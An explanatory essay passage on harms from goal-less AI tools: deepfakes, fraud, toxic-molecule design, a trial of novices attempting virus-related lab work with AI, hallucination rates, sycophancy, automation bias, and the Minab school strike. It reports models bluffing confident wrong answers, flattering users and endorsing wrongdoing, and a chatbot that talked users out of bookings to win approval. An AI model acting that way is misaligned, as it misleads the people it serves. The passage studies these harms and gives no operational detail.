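Many harms can occur without a feedback loop between a model and its users, in which some process keeps the outputs that had a certain effect. A single picture can humiliate the person in it, and a single wrong answer can injure a reader who acts on it. How much these harms count against tool-like AI depends on whether older tools did the same damage, whether an agent would do more, and how bad the worst case could be.

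### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Karnofsky's route planner is safe partly because its user can look at a bad route and ignore it. That doesn't protect the victim of a sexual deepfake, a fabricated picture or video that shows a real person naked or having sex, because the victim is not the one who asked for it. The harm is done once other people see the deepfake, so nobody has to carry out a plan.

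The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces images of child sexual abuse, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of it in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The count depends partly on where its analysts looked, but most of the rise probably came from video generators becoming realistic and cheap. Forgers could already edit photographs, but a convincing fake took skill and time. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request.

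Fraud is also much older than generators, which mainly make it cheaper. If a share p of targets pay an average of v, and each attempt costs c, a swindler's average profit per target is

p · v − c.

Suppose a swindler spends half an hour, worth $10, tailoring a letter to one person, and one target in 1,000 pays $5,000. The average return is $5 a letter, so the swindler loses $5 on each one. If a text generator writes equally persuasive letters for a cent each, the same fraud makes almost $5 a letter, and people who weren't worth targeting before could become victims.

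Deepfakes can also deceive people who would ignore a fraudulent letter. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were fake. The FBI's complaint centre received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of all losses reported to it. That figure could be too low, because many victims never learn how a message was made. It could also include schemes that merely promised riches from AI.

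A system without goals can still be misused. It has no preferences that would give it a reason to refuse a harmful request, so developers have to train it to refuse or add an external filter. Someone who downloads a model can often remove both safeguards.

An agent would make fraud worse because it could keep up conversations with thousands of targets at once. It would add much less to the harm of a deepfake. Fraud and deepfakes can both do enormous damage in total, but the damage is spread over many separate victims, and it is hard to see how either would cause a single catastrophe, whereas weapons could.

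### Toxic molecules and beginners in a laboratory

In 2022, researchers reported that a model they normally used to design medicines had proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. According to the review article *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, these included known chemical weapons and new structures that the model predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made any of the molecules, and the researchers published the result as a warning, without the operational details. According to the review, the study showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but did not establish whether the new molecules were really toxic.

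The model worked only on molecules and had no goal. Narrowness explains much of the good safety record of route planners, but it did not help here, because a narrow system's safety depends on the task it performs. The study is more than four years old, and it produced only a list of molecules. To turn one into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

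*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots help with practical skill. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

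The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% to complete them with AI and 12% without it.

So few people finished that the trial's result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

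Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

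The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and told them to order the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. Between weeks two and eight, the participants using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Some of the protection in this trial therefore came from the models' mistakes. That protection will disappear as models improve and make fewer mistakes, so reducing one harm of tool-like AI can worsen another. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models they tested are now well over a year old, and a scaffold could connect newer ones to automated laboratory equipment, which might replace some of the practical skill that beginners lack. However, the trial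 left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the few who succeeded had not shown that they could do the whole job.

Of the harms that need no goal, a biological weapon is the most likely to become a catastrophe, because a virus can keep spreading after its maker has stopped. Part of this risk existed before AI, since five people completed the core tasks using only the internet. The risk that AI adds depends on how many more people could complete them with a better model, which a study of 153 beginners with mid-2025 models can't establish.

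### Confident answers to questions a model cannot answer

Errors harm people who had no bad purpose. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks each model factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. It then looks at the questions the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

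In late October, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

The rate is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Carbon answered 58 questions in every 100 correctly, which leaves 42. A rate of 11% means that it gave wrong answers to about five of those and declined or partly answered the other 37. The firm also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From this one can work out the figures marked "about":

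| Model | Right answers, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable 5.2 has the most knowledge of these four models, but it guesses on more than half of the questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. It still gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because it has fewer gaps. A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model has more knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of only 8%.

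Calling these answers guesses is also an interpretation, since the rate counts every wrong answer, including any that a model gave because its training text repeated a common mistake. To show that a model represented its answer as uncertain, researchers would have to examine its internal estimates or ask it for a probability. Without that evidence, it is also hard to separate ordinary error from misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it, because their definition depends on whether the system had information that its answer was false.

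Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis, using its own questions, put the same model at 51% that month, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model. Newer models do not always guess less, though. On a revised version of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor 59%.

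The way people score answers explains much of the guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering pays when p − k(1 − p) is above zero, which means

p > k / (1 + k).

If the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is zero, guessing always raises the expected score. If k = 1, guessing raises it only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and if k = 9, only when it is more than 90% likely. A developer who trains or selects models with a test that ignores wrong answers will get a model that bluffs without any plan to deceive anyone. Changing the scoring is much simpler than removing a hidden goal would be. The gap between Gemini and its rivals suggests that developers can already reduce guessing greatly, though Argon also gives fewer right answers than the other three.

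Like encyclopaedias and maps, text generators can give false information. But where a search engine that finds nothing shows an empty page, a text generator can invent a court case and describe it as fluently as a real one. An agent may then act on the invention before anyone reads it. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of relying on an invented fact, the chance that at least one does is 64%. An agent can also look things up and test its work, which lowers the chance at each step, so agency could either increase or reduce errors overall.

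Most wrong answers do limited damage, but the worst case comes from many people relying on the same model. If 1,000 hospitals each write their own dosing rule, and each has a 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake, ten will get it wrong on average, and the others may notice the difference. If all 1,000 copy the rule from one model with the same 1% chance of error, the average number of bad rules is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital is wrong at once, and comparing rules would not reveal the mistake. Testing before release should catch many such errors, but not a mistake that the testers also make.

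### Telling people what they like to hear

Training a model on approval can teach it to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

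One of their comparisons used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. In one example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

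The forum's verdicts are a rough standard, since its voters may be harsher than most people or have different values. The experiments on users depend less on that standard. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two in the preprint. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a more critical AI response. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model the researchers had set up to be flattering or not. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

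People who got flattery rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. The effects did not depend much on age, personality or attitudes to AI, so they are not confined to gullible users. The published version covers three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and an effect appeared after a single interaction.

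These effects are on what people said they would do, measured straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The more realistic experiment produced the smaller effect, half a point out of seven. Every participant received advice from an AI, so the results show that flattering AI advice is worse than critical AI advice, but not whether either is worse than a friend's advice.

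Participants rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model that gave them more, and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings will therefore produce more flattery, and a company that tries to remove it may lose customers.

Evidence on vulnerable people is thinner. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues on chatbots that endorsed users' delusions or told them they had grand significance. Those responses were associated with longer conversations. Endorsement may have kept people talking, or people deep in a delusion may both talk longer and draw more endorsement from the model. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of companion chatbots, reports that researchers have observed emotional reliance among some heavy users and unsafe responses in conversations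 about mental health. It treats manipulation for profit as a hypothesis to test, because that concern rests mainly on companies' incentives and on research into other products.

Flattery is hard to classify as a harm that needs no goal. Bengio and colleagues call it a present-day example of misalignment, but a model can flatter without representing the user's reaction or comparing possible replies. Training may have left it with only a habit of agreement. If so, changing the ratings should be enough to remove the flattery, but a model that pursued approval might find another way to get it. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did this when it switched from making false claims about bookings to talking users out of them.

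Flatterers and horoscopes also please people, but a chatbot is available at any hour and fits its praise to the details of the user's quarrel. An agent could act immediately on its agreement with the user. If it agreed that a colleague deserved an angry email, it might send one straight away, whereas a chatbot would leave the user time to think before writing it.

The likely harm is broad and slow, as people lose marriages and friendships they might have repaired. A catastrophe would need a user with unusual power, such as a head of government whose advisory software endorses a reckless war. Human courtiers have also endorsed rulers' reckless plans, and no study yet shows how much a chatbot would add to that risk.

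### Following advice and losing the skill

Even accurate, unflattering advice can do harm if people stop checking it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were fixed in advance, so the effect didn't require a working AI or a system with a goal.

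Following a program's advice is often sensible, however. Suppose a doctor reads 85% of scans correctly and a program reads 95% correctly. Patients are better off with a doctor who always follows the program than with one who ignores it. But a doctor who caught half the program's errors would be right 97.5% of the time, and always following the program gives up that further gain. An experiment in which the program is wrong unusually often will exaggerate the total harm, though it does show how weak the human check can be.

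Skill can also fade with disuse. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same months, such as the mix of patients.

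*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students who practised without one, but 17% worse than them in a later exam where no one had a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely removed the loss in the exam. Both versions were tools built on the same model, so the harm came from how the designers had the first version answer.

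The later study *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that learners who thought their AI flattered them regulated their own study less and depended on the AI more. Learners who thought it challenged them showed the opposite pattern. These are associations in what learners reported, so students who already depended on AI might have described it differently. Experiments by Glickman and Sharot (2025), summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, provide stronger evidence that interacting with AI changes people's perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and that repeated interaction can amplify biases.

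Trust doesn't always increase over time. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial became more sceptical as the weeks passed, probably because beginners in a laboratory quickly find out when the advice was bad. Students don't find out until the exam, and a doctor who misses a growth may never find out.

Pilots and drivers relied too heavily on autopilots and satnavs before generators existed, and the mammography result would apply to any software with a reputation for accuracy. Generators extend the problem to nearly every kind of mental work, including the writing and judgement that people would otherwise use to check them. An agent leaves people with even less practice because it does the whole task, and it also removes the point at which a person could have said no.

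### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, most of them children, and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

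American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps to select targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. It also reported that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarised the officials' views in a newsletter headlined *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes further than the officials did, since they named reliance on AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon had published nothing.

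Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Both accounts could be true. A program can work as intended and still recommend a school as a target if its data are out of date, and "over-reliance" refers to how people used the program. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not reporting the findings of an inquiry. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

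The official findings would settle some of this. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them. Until it does, outsiders cannot say whether the strike would have happened without Maven.

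The targeting error in Iran might have happened without AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States government blamed outdated maps. In Iran, AI may have added speed. Newsweek reported that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 50 people had shared the checking and worked around the clock, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. Five people would have had about seven minutes per target, barely enough time to order a new satellite image. The Pentagon has not published how many people checked the targets or for how long.

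If the press reports are right, Maven was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it made recommendations and people made the decisions. An autonomous weapon would have removed the human check, but in Minab that check was apparently in place and did not protect the school. Better data, or more time and staff for each decision, would have done more to protect it than any change to the software's goals.

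A false report to a person under pressure could also cause far greater harm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. The system only displayed it, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide whether to believe it. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.
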